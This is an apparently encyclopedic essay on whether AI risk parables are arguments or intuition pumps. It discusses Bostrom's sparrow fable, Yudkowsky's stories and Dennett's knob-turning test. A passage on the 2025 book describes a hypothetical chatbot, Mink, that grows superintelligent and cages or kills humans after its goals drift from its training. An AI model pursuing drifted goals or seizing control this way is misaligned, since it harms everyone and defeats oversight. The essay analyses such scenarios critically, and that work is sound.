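# Whether AI risk parables are arguments or intuition pumps

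## What the parables are and what is disputed

AI risk parables are short invented stories meant to teach a general lesson about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the discussion concerns two writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been publishing such stories since at least 2007. Admirers and critics disagree about whether such a story gives readers any reason to believe its lesson.

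In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a fire has trapped your aged mother in a building. You use a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but you have a device called an Outcome Pump. The device has no mind. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so the only history anyone lives through is one where it does. You can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. If heads brings a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

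You can't give the pump instructions in English. Instead, you hold up a photograph so that its scanners can identify your mother, and you make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air, away from the centre, which meets your specification. Pressing the Emergency Regret Button on the side of the pump would almost certainly cause a reset, whatever the other settings, but a burning beam flattens you before you reach it.

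If you forbid explosions, your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then leaves the story and continues in plain prose. You want her alive, but also unburned and not terrified, and you would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. The list has no obvious end. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

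The story is fictional, and the Outcome Pump does not exist. Many readers still feel they have understood something from it, though they disagree about what. For example, quinesie, a newcomer to LessWrong, the discussion forum where many of these stories circulate, took the pump as an analogy for an AI whose makers tell it to maximise something people say they want, when what they really want is much more complicated. Yudkowsky had given readers some reason to think of AI. In *Lost Purposes*, another 2007 essay, he described people who go astray by making wishes to the genie of an imagined AI.

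In May 2024, however, seventeen years after the story appeared, Yudkowsky placed a note above it complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that its point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description, and that the story is not literally about an AI. That complexity affects how much someone would have to get a machine to *want*. A machine could predict your wishes perfectly and still not care about them.

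### Some terms

A parable is a short invented story told to convey a general claim, called its moral. The term here includes fables. As the Outcome Pump shows, the moral a reader takes away can differ from the one the author intended.

An argument is one or more premises offered as reasons for a conclusion. "People care about more things than they can list, so no list of instructions will cover everything they care about" is an argument, and it can be made without the story of the burning building.

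A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone considers in order to learn something about a general claim. The stock example is the trolley problem, in which you must decide whether to turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. The same story can serve as a parable and as a thought experiment, depending on whether the teller is passing a lesson on or the listener is checking it. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher, coined the term intuition pump for a thought experiment built to make a conclusion feel obvious. (The likeness of names may confuse: the Outcome Pump is a device inside a story, while an intuition pump is a kind of story.)

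### The stories

In Bostrom's "Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows" (2014), a flock imagines how easy life would be with an owl to build the nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. An elder sends everyone off to find an owlet or an egg. A sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first think about how to tame an owl, and the elder answers that taming sounds very difficult and can wait until they have one. Two or three birds stay behind to work on the problem. They have no owl to practise on, and they fear the flock will return before they find a solution. Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends. His intended moral is that people should learn how to control a machine far more capable than themselves before they build it.

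In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky (2008) invents a species, the Pebblesorters, that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members can't explain what makes a heap correct. They once revered heaps of 91, then came to see these as a mistake, and two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher set a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103. An attentive reader notices that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles (91 is 7 times 13, and 1,957 is 19 times 103).

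The Pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligence. A few of them warn that the machines might settle on heaps of 8. The rest press ahead, because they think any mind stupid enough to build a heap of 8 would be too stupid to be a threat. The intended moral is that greater intelligence does not by itself lead a mind to adopt its makers' values. Readers have emphasized different points in this parable too. *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2012) reproduces the LessWrong wiki's one-line summary, which describes a society that doesn't understand its own values. One commenter under the original post drew nearly the opposite lesson from Yudkowsky's, arguing that a superintelligent AI would see at once that its makers meant primes, so an AI that can talk with its makers will end up with a similar morality.

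"The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a dialogue by Yudkowsky that MIRI published on its site, takes place in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus, where educated people believe that the Sun circles the Earth. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. She worries that a rocket aimed at where the Moon appears in the sky won't reach it, and that nobody knows how to plot a path that would. Her colleagues are trying to find the speed at which an ideal cannonball would circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso, a sceptic, takes this for a plan to fire people into space from cannons. He would rather add steering fins and correct course on the way.

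The intended moral concerns research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Yudkowsky argues that the field is still too confused to aim an AI at any goal, and that the way to resolve this confusion is to work on simplified problems, as MIRI does, even though its abstract mathematics may look remote from any real machine. As with the pebbles, the reader already knows what the characters don't, since anyone who has heard of Newton knows that Beth is right.

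The longest of these stories is Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, an amateur chess player in Skewers, Washington, believes that he belongs to the game's "top tier" and that players in this tier have different strengths, with none simply better than another. He puts his chances against a visiting International Master at 40%. A young woman named Tessa points out that such odds would require a rating of about 2330, and offers him a bet he should welcome if he believes his own estimate. He declines the bet, loses the game, and then proposes that he and the Master play as a team to cover each other's weaknesses.

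Later, in a grocery, the talk turns to machines. Humman says that nothing can be truly smarter than a human, for the reasons he gave about chess, and Tessa replies that his reasoning would equally prove a human no smarter than a squirrel. Two robots the size of mosquitoes then land on their necks and kill them. The moral is that human intelligence is nowhere near the limit of what is possible, and that the stock arguments to the contrary would also prove things that are clearly false. Some readers objected that Yudkowsky drops the chess story halfway through and just has his characters debate AI. Their objection is useful here because it points to a place in the text where the parable stops and argument begins.

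The remaining parables come from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They mix exposition with fables. In one, set some two million years ago, gods play a board game with living species as pieces. The hominid-god puzzles the other gods by announcing that he has nearly won. The scorpion-god objects that apes have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see where in an ape's metabolism the rocket fuel would come from.

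Mink, an AI in the same book, starts out as a chatbot that its makers train to keep users engaged in conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it growing superintelligent several times over, with a new complication each time:

- With no complications at all, Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat and express delight around the clock.
- With a minor one, it turns out to prefer artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds its own.
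- With a larger one, certain strange inputs satisfy it better than conversation does, and it has its artificial partners send it those for ever.
- With the largest, it has come to like angry partners more than happy ones, for no reason that anyone could have foreseen.

The authors call the first version a toy example and don't expect reality to be so simple. The moral is the title of their fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*, in the book's online supplement). The book's story about alien observers has the same moral. The aliens watch natural selection shape the ancestors of humans and have to guess what such creatures will end up wanting. Selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the creatures it produced went on to want fame and enlightenment, and to invent contraception.

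### Three positions

Disagreement over what such stories do for a reader comes down to three positions, which the later sections weigh:

- A parable is an argument in disguise: take away the sparrows or the chess club, and premises and a conclusion remain for the reader to judge like any others.
- A parable illustrates an argument that its author makes in plain prose, and helps the reader to grasp that argument without adding to the reasons for it.
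- A parable persuades without giving reasons.

Writers of parables often describe their own practice in the second way. MIRI's essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* expressly introduces its comparison with a Moon landing as an analogy to illustrate the institute's research focus. The 2025 book also has a plain-prose counterpart in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement, which states that people developing modern AI play the part of natural selection, not of an engineer. Huntington (2026), a physician who reviewed the book for a family medicine journal, likewise wrote that it uses storytelling, analogies, fables and historical examples to explain the nature and trajectory of AI.

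The pseudonymous blogger cowtrix takes the third position in *The Perils of Parables* and thinks that LessWrong writers use parables far too much. People readily enter imaginary worlds and accept their rules, and cowtrix worries about how easily an entertained listener can be swayed. Cowtrix also objects that a reader who meets the story before the principle reasons from a case someone else picked to the general claim, which is the reverse of how philosophy should proceed. And there are vastly more possible parables than useful ones, so an author may pick a bad one without noticing. Cowtrix grants that the right parable can help greatly in explaining a complex topic. Some critics of the 2025 book have made related complaints about its stories.

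The answer matters to readers deciding how far such a book should change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote theirs in the hope of rallying decision-makers and ordinary people, and they want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, which is a drastic demand. If the Mink parable is an argument in disguise, the reader should identify its premises and ask whether each one holds for real machines. If it is an illustration, the reasons are in the surrounding prose, and the reader should take care not to count them twice. A dozen fables with the same moral would then give no more reason to believe it than one page of plain argument. If the parable gives no reasons at all, the reader should distrust any change in belief that the story alone produced, even though its moral may be true. Readers can go wrong by letting an invented chatbot frighten them, or by dismissing a sound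 argument because it came in a fable.

An early comment on the pebble story shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. Allan Crossman took the story's main point to be that belief in an objective morality is dangerous for AI builders, because they will expect a clever enough machine to discover that morality for itself and won't bother to make it friendly. He was sure that Yudkowsky had mentioned this before, but wrote that this post hit him "far more strongly than the previous ones on this subject". The story may have made clear a premise that the earlier posts had left obscure, he may have finally understood an argument that had been in front of him for weeks, or the humor of the Pebblesorters may have won him over, and his comment is consistent with all three.

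## Dennett's intuition pumps and the test of varying the story

A reader can find out why a story affects them strongly by changing its details and seeing whether it still does. Daniel Dennett recommended this test for intuition pumps, and his favourite example was John Searle's Chinese room, a story about a man in a locked room.

### The Chinese Room and the coining of the term

By the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that their programs understood stories. Given a story about a man who orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, such a program might correctly answer that he didn't eat it. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, asked readers to imagine him in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, based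 only on their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions, and after some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show conclusively that digital computers can't understand language or think, now or in the future.

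The journal printed more than two dozen replies with the paper. In one of them, *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) introduced the term "intuition pump" to describe the room. Such a device, he wrote, is a persuader or a teaching tool, and not typically "an engine of discovery". It gets people to see things as you do once you have seen the truth, or think you have. He added that he loved using intuition pumps, but complained that Searle had won people over with a misleading one.

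Four years later, in his book *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the term for a popular strategy in philosophy generally. According to *Thought Experiments and Disguised Arguments* (Carmo, 2017), he held there that intuition pumps are more like little fables that set the reader's imagination going, and aren't formal arguments that prove conclusions from premises.

Dennett has given different accounts of whether he meant "intuition pump" as an insult. In remarks published in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he said that his first use of the term "was derogatory", because he was denying that the Chinese Room was a proper argument. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he complained that some thinkers had wrongly taken the term to be dismissive. His 1980 reply partly supports both accounts, since it attacks one intuition pump and defends the practice of making them.

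Dennett's view of what intuition pumps are for changed more. In 1980 he saw them as serving people who already had a conclusion, but his 2013 book presents them as tools for thinking that a puzzled person can use to find out what matters to a problem. In an undated talk, *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he said they are most valuable when people are confused about what the right questions are. He also compared them to Aesop's fables, because they are supposed to have a moral. AI risk parables fit this description well, and they also fit his phrase from the talk, "little persuasion machines".

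Dennett admires how long such stories last. He wrote in 2013 that students remember Plato's cave years after they have forgotten the arguments around it, but that can also be a drawback. Goldberg, a former student, complained in a largely favourable review, *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett*, that the 2013 book collects the cleverest parts of Dennett's earlier works in a loose list, so readers don't see his larger project in much detail. A parable that people pass around without its original essay has the same problem.

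### Five knobs

Dennett and the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) and added a commentary. Hofstadter advised treating an intuition pump as a gadget with many settings and turning all the knobs. Readers should distrust the conclusion if the story produces its intuition only because it oversimplifies something important, but simplifications that only leave out irrelevant details do no harm.

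In the commentary, Hofstadter and Dennett describe a whole family of stories in which someone or something carries out a simulation of a mind step by step. They found five knobs:

- **Material.** Searle's simulation consists of paper and symbols. It could also consist of water pipes, or toilet paper and stones, or neurons. Paper makes it seem silly to suppose that the whole arrangement understands anything, and neurons make it seem ordinary.
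- **Level of detail.** A simulation can copy a brain down to the particles inside atoms, or cell by cell, or only at the level of concepts and ideas, which is Searle's setting. A program at that level is easy to picture as a sort of phrasebook. If it copies every neuron, it's harder to say what has been left out.
- **Size.** The simulation could fit in a thimble or fill a planet. Searle's fills a room, and people aren't used to thinking of a room as something that understands.
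- **Who is inside.** Searle puts in a man of normal size who speaks English. Readers imagine being him, and they notice that they wouldn't understand the Chinese. With a mindless mechanism in his place, there is nobody whose ignorance they can share.
- **Speed.** Searle's man performs perhaps one operation every few seconds. Hofstadter and Dennett joke that his answers would arrive at the rate of one per century, with luck, and it is hard to feel that anything so slow is holding a conversation. At millions of operations per microsecond it would reply like anyone else.

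They also note that readers can take the viewpoint of the man in the room or of the Chinese speaker whom the program simulates, and that Searle insists on the man's. Many of his critics gave what he calls the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

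The philosopher John Haugeland proposed a version of the Chinese Room with all five knobs set differently. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to each other. A tiny, incredibly fast demon in her brain tickles each neuron when the missing signal should have arrived, so her brain runs exactly as it would if she were healthy. Searle agreed that she still has a mind, because her neurons have the right causal powers and just need some help from the demon. Hofstadter and Dennett thought he was being inconsistent, because here he listens to the woman and ignores the demon, while in the Chinese Room he listened only to the man.

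But Haugeland's version changes everything at once, so it shows that some difference between the two stories matters to Searle, but not which one. Finding out would require changing the details one at a time, and Hofstadter and Dennett do this only in part. They keep the woman's neurons but enlarge her brain to the size of the Earth, so that a human-sized demon can do the work at human speed. They then decline to guess what Searle would say.

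Searle had already said that the material matters. He thinks understanding is a biological phenomenon, like lactation or photosynthesis, and nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. If he's right, replacing paper with neurons *should* change the verdict on whether the system understands.

The dispute continued in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, partly over a misquotation. Searle had written that the systems reply credits understanding to a person together with "bits of paper", which Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted five times as "a few slips of paper". Dennett apologised for the mistake but denied that their case depended on it. He then varied the size of the system himself, replacing the bits of paper with the Library of Congress and its staff, and asked whether that system might have powers that none of its parts has. Searle replied that size was irrelevant,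 since even a system as big as the Library of Congress would have no way to attach meanings to the symbols.

Searle answers with a separate argument, that rules for handling symbols by their shape can't supply what the symbols mean. This argument doesn't rely on how the room feels to a reader, so Dennett would still have to answer it even if he showed that every intuition about the room comes from a badly set knob. Dennett's claim in 2013 was fairly modest. He thought that a careful look at the many levels of organisation in such a program makes the systems reply seem obviously correct. He concluded that Searle's story fails to prove a thinking computer impossible, but said this doesn't show that the programs Searle criticised understood anything.

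### What an intuition pump can be good for

According to the 2013 book, a well-made intuition pump can be valuable in two ways. If its intuitions are reliable and convincing, it keeps people from making a tempting mistake. If the intuitions still seem dubious, it can direct attention to what is wrong with the story's own assumptions, so it can be useful even to someone who rejects the story's moral.

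One of Dennett's own examples holds up well when its details change. A small child says that her daddy is a doctor. She may know that he helps sick people but not that there are fake doctors, so she seems to understand only part of what she's saying. The example suggests that understanding comes in degrees, and it still does if her father is an actuary, or if we ask how well she understands the word "father".

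Dennett distrusts very outlandish thought experiments. He gives the example of asking whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it were identical to one, atom for atom. He thinks a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. He imagines a philosopher objecting that Galileo also suspended the laws of physics when he ignored friction, and replies with the rule of thumb that the usefulness of a thought experiment is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality."

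Read literally, this rule would exclude most AI risk parables, since sparrows can't talk and the Outcome Pump doesn't exist. But some departures from reality are harmless. Bostrom's sparrows talk so that they can disagree, and a village arguing over whether to raise a tiger cub would work just as well. A better version of the rule would count only departures in the details that produce the intuition, and finding those details requires varying the story.

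### Turning the knobs on the owl

Bostrom's fable makes Scronkfinkle, who wants to solve taming first, look right and the elder look foolish. Four changes to the story test how much that verdict depends on the details.

One detail to vary is the gap in power between the owl and the sparrows. If the owl were a blackbird that a dozen sparrows could chase away, the elder's plan would seem reasonable, since the flock could fetch the bird, see how it behaves and drive it off if it caused trouble. If the owl were a creature that could outwit every sparrow alive, Scronkfinkle's plan would look weak too. Two or three birds thinking hard in an empty nest probably wouldn't be ready for it, and the sensible course might be to leave the egg where it is.

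**The number of owls.** Several owls might hold each other in check or divide the flock between them. Readers can't tell which without knowing how the owls get along, so this change alone doesn't reverse the verdict. If a neighbouring flock already has an owl, the flock has more to lose by waiting, which strengthens the elder's case but doesn't make taming any easier.

Suppose the sparrows can borrow an owlet for a month and return it if it snaps at anyone. Getting an owl is now the best way to learn how to tame one, which supports the elder's plan to find an owl first. Bostrom's version already partly supports this point, because the birds who stay behind to study taming have no owl to practise on. The others are looking for an owlet or an egg, so the flock might be stronger than the owl for a while. But the reversal holds only if an owlet's behaviour predicts a grown owl's. If every owlet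 is gentle until it can hunt, the sparrows learn very little from a month of good behaviour, and Scronkfinkle is again right that they should learn to tame owls before bringing one home.

**Breeding for tameness.** Suppose breeders have kept the gentlest owls of each generation for thousands of years, much as people did with dogs. The flock can now safely fetch an owl, so the verdict reverses. It's less clear which sparrow's view this version supports. The breeders solved the problem of taming before this flock set out, as Scronkfinkle wanted, but they did it by working with live owls, which is closer to the elder's approach.

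So the verdict reverses if the bird is weak, if the flock can test it and send it back, or if breeders have already made it tame. Scronkfinkle seems right because the owl is strong and wild, and the flock can't get rid of it. Anyone who applies the moral to AI assumes that AI is like the owl in these ways. Someone who thinks that developers can test weak systems and withdraw them, or that training makes a system docile as breeding does a dog, can agree with Scronkfinkle about owls but reject Bostrom's moral about AI.

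### Which details are relevant

These reversals don't make the fable a bad one, because a story's verdict should change when a relevant detail does. If a man in a story drinks poison and dies, changing the poison to water saves him, but that doesn't make the original story misleading. Dennett's test reveals a flaw in a story only if the verdict depends on a detail that should make no difference, and someone has to judge which details those are.

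The story alone doesn't show whether changing the material should change the verdict, so each side judges by the theory it already holds. Searle thinks that the material of a brain matters, so he expects the move from paper to neurons to change the verdict. Hofstadter and Dennett think that a machine's mental powers would come from its design and programs, not its material, so they regard a changed verdict as a sign of bias. They acknowledge in *The Mind's I* that these are matters of delicate judgment. Lehtonen (2012) goes further in *Idealization and exemplification as tools of philosophy*, arguing that what counts as relevant depends on one's purpose and point of view, and that Dennett specifies no criteria for telling correct intuitions from incorrect ones.

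Relying on intuitions that stay the same however the story changes doesn't help much, because even a strong, stable intuition can be wrong. In a 1995 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found a "dead obvious intuition" about it and showed that it was false. *Thought Experiments Considered Harmful* (2014) goes further and rejects intuitions as evidence altogether, arguing that they are neural processes poorly suited to the job. It accepts that thought experiments can suggest new hypotheses and identify flaws in established theories. On that view, the owl fable might be a good reason to start investigating whether people could control a very capable machine, but the unease it produces would not be evidence about the answer.

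The theory missing from the owl parable would have to explain what makes a powerful creature controllable. Some of the questions raised by varying the story are easy to settle for birds. Someone who has raised owls could say whether a gentle owlet becomes a gentle adult. But whether a weak AI system's good behaviour predicts that of a stronger one depends on how such systems change as they become more capable, and Bostrom could not answer that by adding details about owls.

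Knob-turning can still be useful to people who have no such theory. Two readers who feel the same about the owl but disagree about AI can go through the settings to find the one on which they differ. They may discover that they disagree only about whether developers could withdraw a bad system, which is a much narrower dispute than whether AI is dangerous. This is Dennett's second kind of usefulness, in which doubts about a story draw attention to its assumptions.

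### Brendel's criteria

The philosopher Elke Brendel (2005), in *Intuition Pumps and the Proper Use of Thought Experiments*, sets out criteria for separating bad intuition pumps from legitimate thought experiments, which Dennett had not done. She treats intuitions as products of experience and existing knowledge, so they can carry information and can also mislead. Like John Norton, she thinks that thought experiments can be rebuilt as arguments. Her requirements, as do Carmo and Lehtonen report them, come to this:

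- Anyone who changes the details of a case must do so in a planned and controlled way, keeping track of how each change affects the rest of the story.
- The changes must rest on specific background theories or hypotheses, and the author must state the relevant ones.
- No relevant aspect of the case may be "under-determined", meaning so unclear that readers can't tell what follows.

Brendel thinks that Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment fails. Putnam imagines a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical formula. He says a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth are in the same mental state but mean different liquids by the word, so meaning can't be only in the head. Brendel objects that Putnam never explains how their mental states could be identical when their worlds differ chemically. Human bodies are mostly water, so the difference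 would extend to the brain. Edmund Gettier's cases do better, in do Carmo's judgment. Gettier described people who have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true only by luck, and he used them to show that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Such cases don't require any change to chemistry, and it's clear what they do change.

Brendel's demand for control affects the first owl knob, the bird's strength. The sparrows want an owl because it is strong, and a blackbird that a dozen sparrows can chase away wouldn't deter a cat. Weakening the bird removes both the danger and the reason for fetching it, so a defender of the fable can fairly say that this variation reverses the verdict by changing what the story is about. Breeding for tameness is a cleaner test, because a tame owl could still be strong.

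Bostrom also doesn't say in the fable how long an owlet would take to outgrow the flock, whether the sparrows could drive a young one away, or whether any flock has ever kept an owl. Readers fill these gaps with what they know about owls, mainly that they eat small birds. Brendel's criteria would require Bostrom to specify such details where they matter. He would need evidence about machines to choose the right details for a moral about them.

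## Whether a thought experiment is an argument

Brendel's view that thought experiments can be rebuilt as arguments is part of a long debate about physics. Physicists sometimes seem to learn how nature works by imagining an experiment that nobody carries out, and philosophers disagree about where that knowledge comes from. John Norton thinks these imagined experiments are ordinary arguments told as stories. James Robert Brown thinks a few of them let people perceive a law of nature directly. Many others hold positions between these two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, revised 2023). If Norton is right, and if his view also holds for parables, readers who have a parable's argument lose no evidence by discarding the story.

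### Galileo's falling stones

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo's character Salviati challenges Aristotle's claim that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. He supposes that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four. If you tie them together, the small stone should slow the large one down and the large one should speed the small one up, so the pair should fall at a speed between four and eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall faster than eight. Salviati concludes that large and small stones fall at the same speed.

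Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, calls Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies arguably the most beautiful ever devised. He doubts the legend that Galileo dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The result would have slightly embarrassed Galileo, because in air a cannon ball lands before a musket ball.

As an argument, the story looks like this:

1. Every falling body has a single natural speed, which only force or resistance can change.
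2. A heavier body has a higher natural speed than a lighter one.
3. A slow body tied to a fast one holds it back, so the pair falls more slowly than the fast body would alone.
4. Two stones tied together make one body, heavier than either stone.
5. The pair therefore falls faster than the large stone alone (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. The pair also falls more slowly than the large stone alone (from 2 and 3).
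7. Statements 5 and 6 can't both be true, so at least one of the premises 1 to 4 is false.

Brown writes the contradiction as H + L > H and H + L < H, where H is the heavy body, L is the light one, and the signs compare speeds of fall.

Very little follows from the contradiction alone. Schrenk (2004) points out in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies* that Salviati adds premise 1 to Aristotle's main claim before his proof starts. A stubborn Aristotelian could also keep the rule that heavier bodies fall faster and give up premise 4 by insisting that two stones tied together with string are still two bodies.

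Galileo's positive conclusion, that large and small stones fall at the same speed, needs the further premise that a body's speed of fall depends only on its weight. With that premise, the conclusion follows. Two stones of equal weight would fall at the same speed, so when you tie them together neither pulls on the other, and the pair falls at that speed too. The same holds for each further stone of that weight you tie on, so ten pounds of stone fall as fast as one pound.

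In air, though, the extra premise is false. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, imagines a gold nugget attached to a parachute made of thin gold leaf. Together they weigh more than the nugget alone but fall more slowly, which is no contradiction because shape also affects how fast things fall. El Skaf (2018), in *The function and limit of Galileo's falling bodies thought experiment*, argues that philosophers have debated Galileo's case without regard to its history and have misrepresented its function. Even so, it remains the example they use to test their theories.

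### Norton's reasons

Norton claims in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that any thought experiment can be rebuilt as an argument, and that the story justifies its outcome only as far as that argument does. He also makes a psychological claim, that a person who works through a thought experiment is actually working through an argument, perhaps with some premises left out. The argument can be informal, and it can make its conclusion merely probable. Norton discusses only science but expects his conclusions to apply elsewhere.

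Norton starts from empiricism, the view that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Someone who imagines two stones on a string observes nothing, so whatever they learn must come from what they already knew. Argument is the only way Norton knows to transform old knowledge while preserving its truth, or at least its likelihood. Some of the old knowledge is tacit, meaning people rely on it without putting it into words. When the ancient philosopher Archytas imagined stretching out his stick at the edge of the universe, he relied on the common experience that space never runs out.

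Norton also reports that he has never found a scientific thought experiment that he couldn't rebuild as an argument, and he has tried the ones his opponents offered as counterexamples. In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) asks readers to imagine an oracle who claims mysterious powers but never predicts anything that people couldn't infer from ordinary experience. Nobody would believe in the oracle's powers, and Norton likewise doesn't believe that thought experiments have special powers, since they never seem to establish anything that arguments can't.

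Another of his reasons is that thought experiments can contradict each other. Suppose a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downward each second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. If you double the rotor's radius and halve the speed at which it turns, it sweeps four times the area but moves the air half as fast. It then moves 2*m* of air each second at speed *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*. Repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still and holds up the helicopter. But a small rotor that stands still gives no lift, and doubling its size doesn't change that, so repeated doubling leads to an infinitely large, motionless rotor that gives no lift.

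Both stories are easy to follow, but at least one must be wrong. Norton rejects the first because it assumes that the endless doubling ends in a physically possible machine. Lift requires a current of air, and in the limit there is no current. He found the mistake by looking for a false premise, and he doubts that his rivals can explain such failures in any other way.

He draws a more general conclusion from examples like this. If thought experiments can go wrong and people can still use them reliably, readers must have some way to identify the good ones from the text alone, without knowing who wrote it. Norton thinks the good ones share a structure that an author can fill in with different details. For example, Newton's thought experiment about a spinning bucket of water works equally well with a wooden bucket or a leather one. Norton calls a system of such structures a logic, in a very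 broad sense of the word.

In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can restate real experiments as arguments too, and nobody concludes that laboratories are dispensable. It also notes that a person may have to carry out the thought experiment before finding the premises. Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the logic of thought experiments*, argues that by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. He recommends that empiricists evaluate thought experiments more like laboratory experiments.

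Michael Bishop raised a different problem in 1999. Einstein imagined a clock in a box, and Niels Bohr worked through the same case taking relativity into account and got a different result. If this is one thought experiment but two arguments, then thought experiments can't simply *be* arguments. Norton answers that Einstein and Bohr had two similar thought experiments. But Bokulich and Frappier emphasise in *On the Identity of Thought Experiments* that people often rework old cases, sometimes for very different ends. Whether a reworked case counts as the same thought experiment may be partly a matter of definition. Either way, two people who discuss the same story may have different arguments in mind.

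### Brown and direct insight

Brown accepts that Norton's view should stand unless someone defeats it, and he tries to defeat it with Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Galileo used no new observations when he moved from Aristotle's theory to his own. His conclusion isn't a truth of logic either, because the world could have been otherwise. If red things fell faster than blue ones, for example, Galileo's method wouldn't produce a contradiction, because tying two red things together doesn't make a redder thing. Brown infers that Galileo had a kind of knowledge that goes beyond experience.

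Brown draws on mathematics to explain how anyone could have such knowledge. The logician Kurt Gödel thought that mathematicians have something like perception of mathematical objects. Brown combines this with a theory that laws of nature are also abstract objects, which it describes as relations between properties that exist outside space and time. If people can perceive mathematical objects, perhaps they can also perceive laws of nature. He allows that such perception can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

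His best reply to Norton is that rebuilding a thought experiment as an argument doesn't show that it was an argument all along. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at them. Someone could show that the bigger person always has more molecules, but it wouldn't follow that we judge size by counting molecules.

Brown also offers a picture that he thinks proves, without an argument, that 1 + 2 + 3 + … + *n* equals *n*²/2 + *n*/2. The picture is a staircase of small squares, with one in the top row, two in the next, and so on down to *n*. The diagonal of an *n*-by-*n* square cuts off a triangle with an area of *n*²/2, and the staircase sticks out past that diagonal by *n* half-squares, which add *n*/2. The standard proof is by mathematical induction, which shows that if the formula holds for one number, it also holds for the next. When Brown asked audiences of mathematicians whether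 they could see that proof in the picture, about half said yes and half said no.

Brown concedes that the staircase example doesn't settle the matter. Norton regards proofs in Euclidean geometry as arguments about figures, and the staircase seems to fit that description even if nobody sees induction in it. Brown's more ambitious example uses imaginary darts to try to refute a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Norton rebuilt the crucial early steps as numbered premises, one of them an analogy with the thin wires on a dartboard. He also argued that the refutation fails.

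Norton mainly objects that nobody knows when this inner perception works. With eyesight, people soon learn that covering one eye spoils depth perception and that dim light hides detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that similar rules might exist for Brown's perception, since someone who is drunk or inattentive probably wouldn't perceive much of philosophical value. But such a rule can't help a sober, attentive reader choose between the two infinite rotors, because that requires finding the false premise.

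### Gendler, Kuhn and mental models

Tamar Szabó Gendler defends a more moderate view in a 1998 paper on Galileo's case. She accepts that an argument can reveal a contradiction, but denies that it can show people which belief to give up. Readers of Galileo's story ignore several logically possible ways to avoid the contradiction, such as treating the tied stones as two bodies. She thinks they do this because they imagine meeting such a case and notice what they would expect to happen. She calls this "constructive participation" and thinks it can reorganise a person's existing beliefs in a way that the bare argument can't.

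Gendler draws on the physicist Ernst Mach, who thought that people have a large store of instinctive knowledge from past experience. One of Mach's favourite examples comes from Simon Stevin. A chain lies over a frictionless ramp with two sloping sides, and most people can't say whether it will slide. Stevin then adds links underneath so that the chain forms a closed loop. If the loop started to slide, its arrangement would never change, so it would have to slide for ever, and nobody believes that. The original chain must therefore have been in balance. You already knew that nothing runs for ever without a source of power, but you didn't see that this was relevant until the extra links were added.

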